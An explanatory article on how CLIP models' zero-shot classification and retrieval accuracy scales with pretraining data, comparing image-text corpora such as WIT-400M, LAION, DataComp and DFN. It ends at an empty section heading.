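# How zero-shot performance in CLIP models scales with pretraining data, and how that scaling differs between image-text corpora

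## What does a CLIP model learn, and what would "exponentially more data" mean?

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) is a method, introduced by OpenAI, for training a computer to match pictures with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained two neural networks to work out which text belonged to which image, using 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. Nobody labelled the images by hand. The trained model chose the right one of 1,000 categories for 76.2% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Earlier methods had managed about 12% under the same condition.

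Those numbers are now out of date. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian et al., 2025) reported 80.3% for a close relative of CLIP trained only on public data. In between, several groups trained CLIP models on other collections of image-text pairs, called corpora, the largest of which held 100 billion pairs. Their results are evidence about how much a larger corpus improves accuracy, and whether the gain depends on where the pairs come from. One common summary is that CLIP models need "exponentially more data" for steady gains. To understand that phrase, you need to know how the models train, how researchers score them, and which quantity "data" refers to.

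### Training on matched pairs

A CLIP model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a vector of several hundred numbers. Image and text vectors have the same number of entries, so a picture can be compared with a caption by scaling each vector to length 1, multiplying the two entry by entry, and adding up the products. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

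Each training step takes a batch of *n* image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. This produces an *n* × *n* table of similarity scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal scores relative to the others in their row and column. All other pairings count as mismatches, even when one image's caption would also describe another image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that this assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect".

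The quantity that training tries to make small is the contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its caption, and *t* is a positive number, also adjusted in training, that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The fraction on the left is the probability the model gives to the matching caption, given the image. The fraction on the right is the probability it gives to the matching image, given the caption. The loss would be 0 if all these probabilities were 1.

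Take a batch of three pairs with *t* = 10 and these invented similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a blue teapot" | "a bus in the rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the teapot | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For the dog photo, the probability of the right caption is *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*¹ + *e*¹), or 0.79. For the teapot photo it is 0.84. For the bus photo it is only 0.42, because the dog caption scores as high as the bus caption. Reading down the columns gives the probability of the right photo for each caption, which is 0.67, 0.91 and 0.42. The loss is the average of the six negative logarithms, 0.44. A model that could not tell the pairs apart would assign one third everywhere and have a loss of log 3, about 1.10. The lower loss here means the model has learned something about which photos and captions match,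 and most of the remaining loss comes from the bus pair.

Real batches are much bigger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, which makes a table of more than a billion entries. The formula doesn't include any list of categories, such as dogs or buses. The encoders learn whatever distinctions help separate the pairs in the batch. If the captions in a corpus use the word "bird" and never name the species, training does little to teach the encoders to tell a warbler from a wren. The source of the pairs might therefore matter as well as their number.

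Zhai and colleagues later proposed SigLIP, a variant that predicts separately for each cell of the table whether the image and caption belong together, so it needs no totals over rows and columns. Some of the largest data experiments use SigLIP. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same corpus, ImageNet accuracy improved with scale in very similar ways, so it is reasonable to read SigLIP results alongside those of standard CLIP.

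### Classification, retrieval and two meanings of "zero-shot"

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a researcher turns each category name into a sentence such as "a photo of a crane", which resembles a web caption more than the name alone does. The text encoder converts each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the model picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Radford and colleagues wrote 80 sentence templates for ImageNet and averaged the resulting vectors for each category. Using sentences and averaging across templates together raised accuracy by almost five points without any change to the model, so accuracy figures are comparable only when the prompts are comparable.

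ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct category the model ranks first, and random guessing would get 0.1%.

Retrieval tests whether the model can match images with captions, rather than assign images to categories. In image retrieval, the query is a caption, and the model ranks a pool of images by their similarity to it. In text retrieval, the query is an image, and the model ranks captions. The score is Recall@K, the share of queries for which a correct match appears among the top K results. The usual tests are MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two sets of photographs with captions that people wrote for the purpose. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used 5,000 test images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from Flickr30K.

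The size of the retrieval pool makes a large difference. The best model that Cherti and colleagues trained had an image-retrieval Recall@5 of 73.4% on MS-COCO and 94.1% on Flickr30K. The same model reached 86.0% on MS-COCO text retrieval, a task that is easier partly because each image has five correct captions. Two-point gains on different tests are therefore not equivalent, and a model with only six points left to gain on Flickr30K will appear to stop improving sooner there than on MS-COCO.

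Researchers call all of these tests "zero-shot", but the term has two meanings, which causes a good deal of confusion. In computer vision it traditionally meant recognising categories absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues deliberately used it more broadly, for testing on a dataset whose labelled training examples the model had never used. For example, one of ImageNet's categories is the tench, a freshwater fish. A CLIP model that labels a tench correctly has done so zero-shot in the broad sense. But the web contains many captioned photographs of tench, and if the pretraining corpus includes them, the model has seen the concept many times. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the older meaning and argues that most of CLIP's results are not zero-shot.

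Both sides can be right because they describe different things. The broad sense still requires that the test images be absent from the corpus, which researchers can check. Cherti and colleagues searched a public corpus of about 400 million pairs for near-copies of test images and found about 1% of ImageNet's there. The share was 3.8% for a companion set of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Removing those copies lowered accuracy on that set from 89.32% to 89.21%, so leaked test images do not explain the scores.

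### Four quantities that can grow

"More data" can refer to at least three things, and a fourth quantity, computing power, usually grows along with them.

The size of a corpus is the number of unique image-text pairs it contains. The number of samples seen is how many pairs the model processes during training, counting repeats. Radford and colleagues had 400 million unique pairs and went through them 32 times, for 12.8 billion samples seen. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of unique pairs, training models on corpora of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs for 100 billion samples each. Training therefore went through the smallest corpus 100 times and the largest once.

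Training on a repeated image-text pair probably improves a model less than training on a new one. From smaller runs with few or no repeats, Nezhurina and colleagues predicted that a CLIP-like model also trained to caption images would reach 82.0% on ImageNet after 12.8 billion samples. When they trained it by repeating a corpus of 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, it reached 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to repetition. That seems plausible, but a proper test would need an open corpus of 12.8 billion different pairs, which they did not have.

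Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, roughly the number of samples seen multiplied by the operations needed to process each one. Cherti and colleagues report that their smallest model needs 7.4 billion multiply-and-add operations per pair, while their H/14 model, whose retrieval scores appear above, needs 191 billion. Switching from the small model to the large one therefore multiplies compute by about 26 with the same number of pairs. Many published curves plot accuracy against compute, which combines the effects of larger models and more data, so their slopes don't show how much accuracy improves with more data alone.

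Concept frequency is the number of pairs in a corpus that contain a given concept. Udandarao and colleagues count a pair only when the concept appears in both the image and the caption. Unlike the other quantities, concept frequency varies within a single training run, because the same corpus contains thousands of examples of dogs and perhaps a dozen of wormsnakes. If a concept appears in one pair per million, a corpus of 400 million pairs has 400 examples of it, and a corpus of 100 billion pairs with the same mix would have 100,000.

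### Three shapes for the curve

Researchers have mostly used one of three formulas to describe what happens when one of these quantities, *N*, grows while everything else keeps pace or stays fixed.

The log-linear trend is

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_{10} N$$

and each tenfold increase in *N* adds *b* points. The power law describes the error, which for classification is 100% minus the accuracy:

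$$\text{error} = aN^{-c}$$

Under a power law each tenfold increase removes a fixed proportion of the error that is left. The size of the exponent *c* sets how large that proportion is. The last formula adds a floor, *E*, often called the irreducible error, which the curve approaches and never crosses:

$$\text{error} = aN^{-c} + E$$

Each formula has its own constants. The table below uses invented ones, chosen so that all three curves start at 40% accuracy with 10 million pairs and reach 50% with 100 million. The floor is 20%.

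| Pairs | Log-linear accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a power law (%) | Accuracy under a power law with a floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 100 million | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 billion | 60.0 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| 10 billion | 70.0 | 65.3 | 63.1 |
| 100 billion | 80.0 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| 1 trillion | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| 10 trillion | 100.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 |
| 100 trillion | 110.0 | 83.3 | 74.7 |

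The log-linear trend can't hold at every scale. It gives an impossible accuracy of 110% in the last row, and a negative accuracy below 1,000 pairs. It can only describe the middle of a curve that bends at both ends.

Over a middle range, though, it can be a very good description. At a thousandth of the data where the line becomes absurd, the three columns are still within 13 points of each other, and at 1 billion pairs they differ by 2.5 points at most. When Cherti and colleagues trained the same small model twice with identical settings, the ImageNet results differed by 0.4 points. Telling the curves apart therefore takes many measurements over a wide range, and early studies had few. Cherti and colleagues used three training lengths, from 3 to 34 billion samples, while Nezhurina and colleagues used eleven, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion.

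Nezhurina and colleagues also give the fullest reasoning for a floor. They require a formula whose error is always positive, always falls as compute grows, and levels off at some value *E* above zero, because both the task and the training method limit what is achievable. For example, ImageNet limits achievable accuracy by giving each photograph a single correct label, even when the photograph contains two objects. Another constant in their formula flattens the curve at very small scales, where a model is barely better than guessing. They fit the formula twice, first with compute as *N* and then with samples seen.

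Wang and colleagues fitted a separate power law with an error floor for each of their three corpora. For their largest model, the estimated floor on ImageNet error was 26.7% with the corpus of 1 billion pairs, 24.5% with 10 billion and 23.3% with 100 billion. "Irreducible" is too strong a word for these floors, because they limit only what further training on the same corpus could do, and the larger corpora had lower floors.

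Exponents from fits with and without a floor also can't be compared directly. Including a floor holds part of the error constant, so the rest has to shrink faster to fit the same measurements. In the table above, *c* is 0.08 without the floor and 0.12 with it, although the two curves are almost the same at first. Cherti and colleagues, with no floor and compute as *N*, found an exponent of 0.11 for ImageNet error on their public corpora. Wang and colleagues, with a floor, found 0.52 on their largest corpus. This difference doesn't mean that the second group's models improve five times faster.

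### Diminishing returns, described from the other side

Turning the log-linear formula around gives the amount of data needed for a given accuracy:

$$N = 10^{(\text{accuracy}-a)/b}$$

The data requirement is called exponential because each equal step in accuracy multiplies the number of pairs needed by the same factor. In the table, going from 40% to 50% takes 90 million additional pairs, going from 50% to 60% takes 900 million, and going from 60% to 70% takes 9 billion. Adding data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. A million extra pairs raise accuracy by 0.4 points when added to 10 million, but by only 0.004 points when added to 1 billion.

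Needing "exponentially more data" means that each added image-text pair improves accuracy by less as the corpus grows. It does not mean that accuracy rises exponentially with data. If one corpus gives a gain of ten points per tenfold increase in data and another gives five, the first has a steeper line on a graph with a logarithmic data axis, but each added pair still adds less as either corpus grows.

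If the power law is the better description, "exponentially more data" even understates how much data high accuracy requires. In the power-law column above, moving from 50% to 60% takes about 17 times as much data, and moving from 70% to 80% takes about 170 times as much. With the exponent of 0.11 that Cherti and colleagues measured, halving the ImageNet error would take roughly 545 times the compute. Whether that is worth it depends on the price of image-text pairs and computing. Wang and colleagues describe power-law returns as "diminishing, but *still worthwhile*", which is consistent with the mathematics.

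Udandarao and colleagues interpret their log-linear trend more harshly, as a sign that CLIP models learn inefficiently. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show this. All three formulas have diminishing returns, so a good learner and a poor one could both follow any of them. They would differ in how high the curve sits and how fast it rises. Calling a model inefficient therefore requires something to compare it with.

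*N* in their trend line is the frequency of a concept in the pretraining data. They conclude that models need exponentially more data "on a concept" to improve steadily on that concept. That qualification is often omitted, including in their own abstract. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), for example, restates the finding as a need for exponentially more pretraining data, without mentioning concepts. The two claims are equivalent only if the corpus keeps the same mix of concepts as it grows, so that ten times as many image-text pairs include ten times as many pictures of tench. A corpus that grows by adding holiday snapshots may contain no more pictures of wormsnakes than before. How the mix changes depends on where the pairs are collected and how they are filtered.

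## Where do the image-text corpora come from, and how do they differ?

Most image-text pairs come from Flickr or from alt-text. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, the photographer's own title or description serves as the caption. Alt-text is the text that a web page's author attaches to an image for people who can't see it. It is available in enormous quantities because Common Crawl, a public archive, has been saving copies of web pages since 2008.

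Much of this text is useless for training, for example because it is a list of search keywords or has nothing to do with the picture. Each group of researchers therefore set its own rules for which pairs to keep, and the corpora differ more in these rules than in where the pairs came from.

| Corpus | Pairs | Source | Selection rule | Language | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC100M | 99.2 million photos | Flickr | Creative Commons licence, almost no other filter | Any | Yes |
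| YFCC15M | 15 million | YFCC100M | Title or description in natural English | Mostly English | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 3.3 million | Alt-text | Strict filters, with general terms in place of names | English | Yes, as links |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 12.4 million | Alt-text | Looser filters, with only people's names replaced | English | Yes, as links |
| WIT-400M | 400 million | Unnamed public web sources | Text contains one of 500,000 queries, up to 20,000 pairs each | English queries | No |
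| MetaCLIP | 400 million, 1 billion or 2.5 billion | Common Crawl | Reconstruction of the WIT-400M rule | English | Code and statistics |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Common Crawl | CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 | English | Released as links |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion, including 2.32 billion in English (LAION-2B) | Common Crawl | CLIP similarity of at least 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest | Over 100 | As Re-LAION-5B since August 2024 |
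| CommonPool (DataComp) | 12.8 billion | Common Crawl | No unsafe content or copies of test images | Any | Yes, as links |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | CommonPool | English, similar to ImageNet, top 30% by CLIP similarity | English | Yes, as links |
| DFN-2B | About 2 billion | CommonPool | Top 15% by a specially trained filter | No separate rule | Yes, as links |
| WebLI | 10 billion images, 12 billion alt-texts | Public web | No similarity cut-off for the full set | 109 languages | No |

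### Flickr photographs

*YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) contains 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that Flickr users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on certain conditions. The researchers excluded only items that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other". They included as many videos and photos with a recorded location as they could, which made up about half the collection, and chose the rest at random. The most common user tags include "baby", "dog", "beach" and "travel", so the collection largely shows what people photograph in their own lives.

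The text is less useful than the photos. Radford and colleagues found that many titles were camera-generated file names and many "descriptions" were exposure settings. They kept only the photos with a title or description in natural English, which reduced the collection to 15 million.

The name YFCC15M refers to two different datasets. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) compared OpenAI's version with a 15.4-million-pair version made for DeCLIP, a variant of CLIP. English words made up 72% of the text in OpenAI's version and 92% in DeCLIP's. Studies that report results for YFCC15M may therefore have used different data.

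### Cleaned-up alt-text

For *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) extracted captioned images from billions of web pages and filtered them down to about 3.3 million pairs. They removed images of the wrong size or format, captions with the wrong grammar, and pairs whose caption shared no words with the labels that Google's image-recognition software gave the image. Finally, they replaced names with general terms, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". This suited the original purpose of training software to write captions, but it keeps a CLIP model trained on these pairs from learning names such as "Zanzibar".

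*Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) loosened the older corpus's separate filters on images and text, kept the check that compared the two, and replaced only people's names in the captions. The resulting corpus was larger and noisier. Two annotators rated 100 of its pairs and judged the caption a good match for the image in 76.6% of them, compared with a reported 90.3% for the older corpus.

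The mix of concepts changed as well. The number of pairs grew less than fourfold, but mentions of "jellyfish" rose from 456 to 2,901 and mentions of "mangosteen" from 0 to 212. Captions in the new corpus are about twice as long, which accounts for part of the increase, but the looser filters also increased the examples of some concepts by a much larger factor than the number of pairs.

### OpenAI's list of queries

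To build WIT-400M, Radford and colleagues began with a list of about 500,000 search queries. The list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often appear together, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the remaining concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query, choosing pairs whose text contained it.

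OpenAI did not say which websites the pairs came from and has kept the corpus private. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes it as unreleased.

The limit of 20,000 has a large effect. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild the corpus from Common Crawl using a similar list, and found 1.6 billion pairs that matched at least one entry. The word "photo" alone matched 54 million texts, while 114,000 entries matched nothing. Only 16,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The limit therefore drastically reduces the number of examples for the most common terms while keeping every example of the rare ones.

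The reconstruction, MetaCLIP, copies OpenAI's method rather than its data. Xu and colleagues had to estimate two of the thresholds for the query list, and they could not know whether OpenAI had used Common Crawl. They released their code and the number of matches for each entry. They also built two larger versions from a pool of 10.7 billion matching pairs. The version with 1 billion pairs keeps the limit of 20,000, and the version with 2.5 billion raises it to 170,000, which includes more pairs that match common terms.

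OpenAI called its corpus WIT, short for WebImageText. Srinivasan and colleagues introduced an unrelated public dataset in 2021, the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset, which is also called WIT. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists 5.5 million English pairs for the Wikipedia set and 400 million pairs for OpenAI's, so readers can usually tell from the size which one a paper is discussing.

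### LAION's similarity filter

LAION, a non-profit organisation, wanted to give researchers a public corpus on the scale of WIT-400M. OpenAI had not released its data, but it had released trained CLIP models, and LAION used one of them to choose the pairs. For LAION-5B, the selection worked as follows:

1. A program searched Common Crawl's records for links to images that had alt-text.
2. Language-detection software sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts whose language it could not identify.
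3. The program downloaded the images. It dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and potentially malicious files.
4. A small OpenAI model called ViT-B/32 converted each English text and its image into vectors, and the program calculated their cosine similarity. A multilingual CLIP model did the same for other languages.
5. The program deleted English pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and all other pairs below 0.26.

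The last step removed about 90% of the 50 billion pairs that had reached it. For the earlier LAION-400M dataset, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) reports a cut-off of 0.3, chosen by looking at examples. *T-MARS* (2023) incorrectly gives this cut-off as 0.281. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues, 2023) describes LAION-400M as filtered for English, but the original paper lists no language filter.

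A similarity filter can delete good pairs. In the invented training batch from earlier, the dog photo had a similarity of 0.30 with its caption, and the bus photo had 0.20. LAION-5B's rule would keep the dog and delete the bus, even though the bus's caption, "a bus in the rain", was correct. A correct pair may score badly just because the scoring model is bad at recognising what is in the picture. If OpenAI's model has trouble with wrens, the filter is more likely to remove correctly captioned photos of wrens from LAION, leaving models trained on it with fewer wren photos to learn from.

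LAION collected its own image-text pairs but filtered them with OpenAI's CLIP model, which was trained on OpenAI's private corpus, WIT-400M. Which pairs it kept therefore depends partly on what was in WIT-400M, and Xu and colleagues describe the filter as a way of distilling information from that corpus.

Selecting pairs with OpenAI's query list leads to different mistakes, because the list is matched only against the text. A photo of a coffee mug with the alt-text "wren" would match, and so would a photo of a wren too blurry for any model to identify. LAION's filter would probably reject both. LAION also had no limit on pairs per concept, so subjects that are very common on the web could stay that way in the corpus. LAION-400M and WIT-400M are almost the same size, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same mix of concepts.

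### One pool, several selections

For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built one large pool of image-text pairs, CommonPool. They invited other researchers to filter it in different ways and compare the resulting CLIP models under fixed training settings.

DataComp collected about 88 billion image links with alt-text from Common Crawl's records from 2014 to 2022. It tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing sexually explicit, threatening and otherwise unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. DataComp drew the final 12.8 billion from these at random and blurred the faces.

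Their own selection from this pool, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion pairs, and some later papers call it DataComp-1.4B. Each pair needed an English caption of reasonable length and a similarity score in the top 30%, this time according to a larger OpenAI model. Gadre and colleagues also sorted the images into 100,000 clusters and kept only pairs whose images fell in the clusters closest to ImageNet's training photographs.

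Fang and colleagues replaced these rules with a single model trained to filter data, called a data filtering network (DFN). They trained one of OpenAI's CLIP models further on a private set of 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, then fine-tuned it on the training portions of MS-COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. DFN-2B is the 15% of CommonPool that this model scored highest. They released DFN-2B and also made a larger corpus, DFN-5B, from a pool of 42 billion images.

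DataComp-1B and DFN-2B were both selected partly using training data from the standard tests. CLIP models trained on them can still count as zero-shot in the broad sense, but the corpora probably contain more images of the kind that ImageNet tests, so a high ImageNet score may overstate how well these models do on other subjects. OpenAI's models also played a part in selecting both corpora, as they did for LAION. Because LAION, DataComp-1B and DFN-2B all take their pairs from the same archive, comparing them is mostly a comparison of filters.

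Google's WebLI covers many more languages. In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages from the public web, then removed images that were near-copies of those in 68 test and training datasets. They described the corpus but did not release it. They trained their own model on only the highest-scoring 10% of pairs, about 1 billion, so "trained on WebLI" can mean different amounts of data.

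### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material, more than 1,000 of them according to Data Phoenix's *LAION introduced Re-LAION 5B*. LAION responded that its datasets contained only links, not images, and that it had filtered out illegal content before release, though the filter had evidently missed some.

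LAION took the dataset offline. The Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with Stanford and two child-protection organisations. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* puts the number of deleted links at 2,236, about one in every 2.6 million, which is too few to noticeably affect a CLIP model's accuracy. The interruption mattered more for research, because for eight months nobody could get the largest public multilingual corpus from its publisher, and anyone who kept an old copy could not share it without also sharing the illegal links.

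### Dead links

Far more data is lost when web pages disappear. The public alt-text corpora are lists of image links and captions, so each new user has to download the images again. When Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded DFN-2B and the English part of Re-LAION for their 2025 study, about 30% of the links in each were dead, which left them with 1.4 billion pairs from each corpus.

Some of CC12M's addresses had already expired in 2021, the year its paper appeared, so *LiT* (2021) used only 10 million of its 12 million pairs. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) lists CC12M at 9.3 million images, without explaining the difference.

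As a result, nobody can repeat an old experiment exactly unless someone has kept the images. LAION-2B is a list of image links, so the training data depend on when a researcher downloads the images. If a model trained on a recent download scores lower than one from 2022, the cause might be fewer unique pairs or a change in the mix, since online shops may well delete their product photos sooner than museums delete pictures of their collections. The loss is most serious for rare concepts. A corpus with a dozen pictures of wormsnakes could easily be down to eight, or to none if they were all on one website.

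Gadre and colleagues published a hash of each image in CommonPool so that users can check whether the image at a URL has changed and avoid training on a substitute. The hashes can't be used to recover missing images.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across years. Nezhurina and colleagues, for example, compared Re-LAION, DataComp and DFN at 1.4 billion pairs each, so dead links did not leave one corpus larger than the others. Outsiders can't make even an approximate copy of WIT-400M, so they can test the models OpenAI released but can't train a new one on half the corpus to see how much accuracy drops.

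## How much do classification and retrieval improve when one corpus grows?

To measure the effect of adding image-text pairs, researchers need to take them all from one source, as Cherti and colleagues did with LAION. They trained CLIP models on corpora of about 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion English pairs, for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples seen. They varied corpus size and training length separately, so their results help show whether a model improves because it sees new pairs or because it trains for longer.

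### The LAION experiment

The model names describe the image encoder. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. The letter gives the size of the network (B for base, L for large, H for huge, g for giant), and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches mean more patches per image, which takes more computation. Compared with ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 takes almost three times as much computation per image-text pair, and ViT-L/14 takes about twelve times as much.

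The smallest corpus is part of LAION-400M, and the largest, LAION-2B, is the English part of LAION-5B. Each run was trained separately, with a learning-rate schedule fitted to its length. The table gives ImageNet top-1 accuracy and MS-COCO image-retrieval Recall@5, both in percent.

| Model | Samples seen | ImageNet, 80M pairs | ImageNet, 400M | ImageNet, 2B | COCO, 80M pairs | COCO, 400M | COCO, 2B |
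|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3B | 51.94 | 57.12 | 57.36 | 51.04 | 56.29 | 57.01 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13B | 56.46 | 63.23 | 62.53 | 54.67 | 61.90 | 61.66 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34B | 56.43 | 64.06 | 66.47 | 54.72 | 62.28 | 65.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3B | 57.55 | 62.68 | 61.82 | 55.83 | 60.85 | 61.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13B | 60.24 | 67.00 | 68.13 | 57.83 | 63.64 | 66.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34B | 61.28 | 69.00 | 70.22 | 58.84 | 65.81 | 67.73 |
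| ViT-L/14 | 3B | 61.14 | 69.31 | 68.93 | 58.42 | 65.63 | 66.21 |
| ViT-L/14 | 13B | 63.96 | 73.06 | 73.10 | 59.18 | 68.40 | 69.16 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34B | 64.83 | 73.94 | 75.20 | 59.84 | 68.62 | 71.08 |
| ViT-g/14 | 13B | – | – | 76.66 | – | – | 72.40 |
| ViT-H/14 | 34B | – | – | 77.97 | – | – | 73.43 |

The 29 runs took more than a million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), which is why the two biggest models have only one entry each and almost no run was repeated.

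### Gains per doubling

Take ViT-L/14 at 34 billion samples seen. Growing the corpus from 80 million to 400 million pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.11 points. That is a fivefold increase, or 2.32 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 3.9 points. Growing it again to 2.32 billion pairs takes another 2.5 doublings and added only 1.26 points, or 0.5 per doubling. The same model took other tests as well:

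| Test of ViT-L/14 at 34B samples seen | 80M pairs | 400M | 2B | Gain per doubling, 80M to 400M | Gain per doubling, 400M to 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.83 | 73.94 | 75.20 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Five variants of ImageNet | 54.23 | 65.25 | 67.55 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Average of 35 classification tasks | 45.70 | 52.83 | 54.63 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | 59.84 | 68.62 | 71.08 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
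| MS-COCO text retrieval | 75.96 | 83.44 | 84.00 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | 85.70 | 91.28 | 92.92 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Flickr30K text retrieval | 96.90 | 97.70 | 98.70 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Beyond 400 million pairs, MS-COCO image retrieval gained about twice as much per doubling as ImageNet classification. Text retrieval on the same photographs gained less than ImageNet did, so this difference does not establish that retrieval in general needs more data. Flickr30K text retrieval is the only row where the gain per doubling did not shrink, but its scores are too close to 100% to be informative. Its last one-point gain comes from 10 of 1,000 photographs.

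These results are not log-linear. If ViT-L/14 had kept gaining 3.9 points per doubling, it would have reached about 84% on ImageNet with LAION-2B, almost nine points more than it did. A power law without an error floor also predicts too high an accuracy, about 81%. Adding a floor of about 24.6% error lets the power law match all three measurements, but that is not evidence for it, because a curve with three adjustable constants can match almost any three points. Even if this floor exists for ViT-L/14, it is not a limit of LAION itself, since ViT-H/14 had an error of 22.0% after training on the same corpus for the same number of samples.

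Cherti and colleagues' power laws for the LAION models don't show this flattening because they relate error to compute rather than corpus size.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Many of the differences in the grid are a point or less, so it matters how much results vary by chance. Cherti and colleagues report a variation of "around 0.1%" between their two identical ViT-B/32 runs, but the accuracies were 63.28% and 63.67%, a difference of 0.39 points. Two runs are too few to establish the usual spread, but a gap of less than half a point is weak evidence of a real difference.

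LAION-400M might also differ from LAION-2B in more than size, because LAION built the two separately and used a stricter similarity cut-off for the smaller one. To check, the researchers trained ViT-B/32 for 13 billion samples on 400 million pairs drawn at random from LAION-2B. The model reached 63.56% on ImageNet, compared with 63.37% when trained on LAION-400M. That gap is smaller than the one between the two identical runs, so LAION-400M can fairly be treated as a smaller version of LAION-2B, at least for ImageNet.

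Larger corpora may also score better because they are more likely to contain copies of test images. The search of LAION-400M found apparent copies of 1.1% of MS-COCO's images and 1.3% of Flickr30K's. The share was highest, at 5.15%, for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet categories. Removing the copied drawings from the test changed ViT-H/14's accuracy from 66.57% to 66.59%. Nobody repeated this check for retrieval, and the search did not cover LAION-2B. Still, if copies of 5% of a test's images barely affect accuracy, copies are unlikely to explain much of the gains on the other tests.

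Differences in training settings are harder to dismiss. Batch sizes in the grid range from about 33,000 to 90,000 pairs, and larger batches help slightly. In a control experiment, raising the batch size from about 32,000 to 86,000 and retuning the learning rate increased ViT-B/32's accuracy from 62.9% to 63.37%. In one of the grid's oddest results, ViT-B/32's accuracy at 13 billion samples seen fell from 63.23% to 62.53% when the corpus grew from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. The LAION-400M run used the large batches and the LAION-2B run used the small ones, so batch size could account for most of that fall, and chance for the rest.

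At 34 billion samples the imbalance is reversed, so ViT-B/32's gain of 2.41 points from the larger corpus is probably about half a point too big. The three ViT-L/14 runs of that length used the same learning rate and batches of 86,000 to 90,000 pairs, so batch size explains little of the difference between them.

Growing the corpus from 80 million to 400 million pairs raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 9 points. These gains are all real by a rough threshold of half a point, or a full point where batch sizes differ. The gains from 400 million to 2 billion pairs at 34 billion samples seen are much smaller but probably also real, since all three models improved on both ImageNet and MS-COCO. At 3 and 13 billion samples seen, most of the ImageNet differences between the two larger corpora are too small to interpret.

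### When more pairs, or more training, makes no difference

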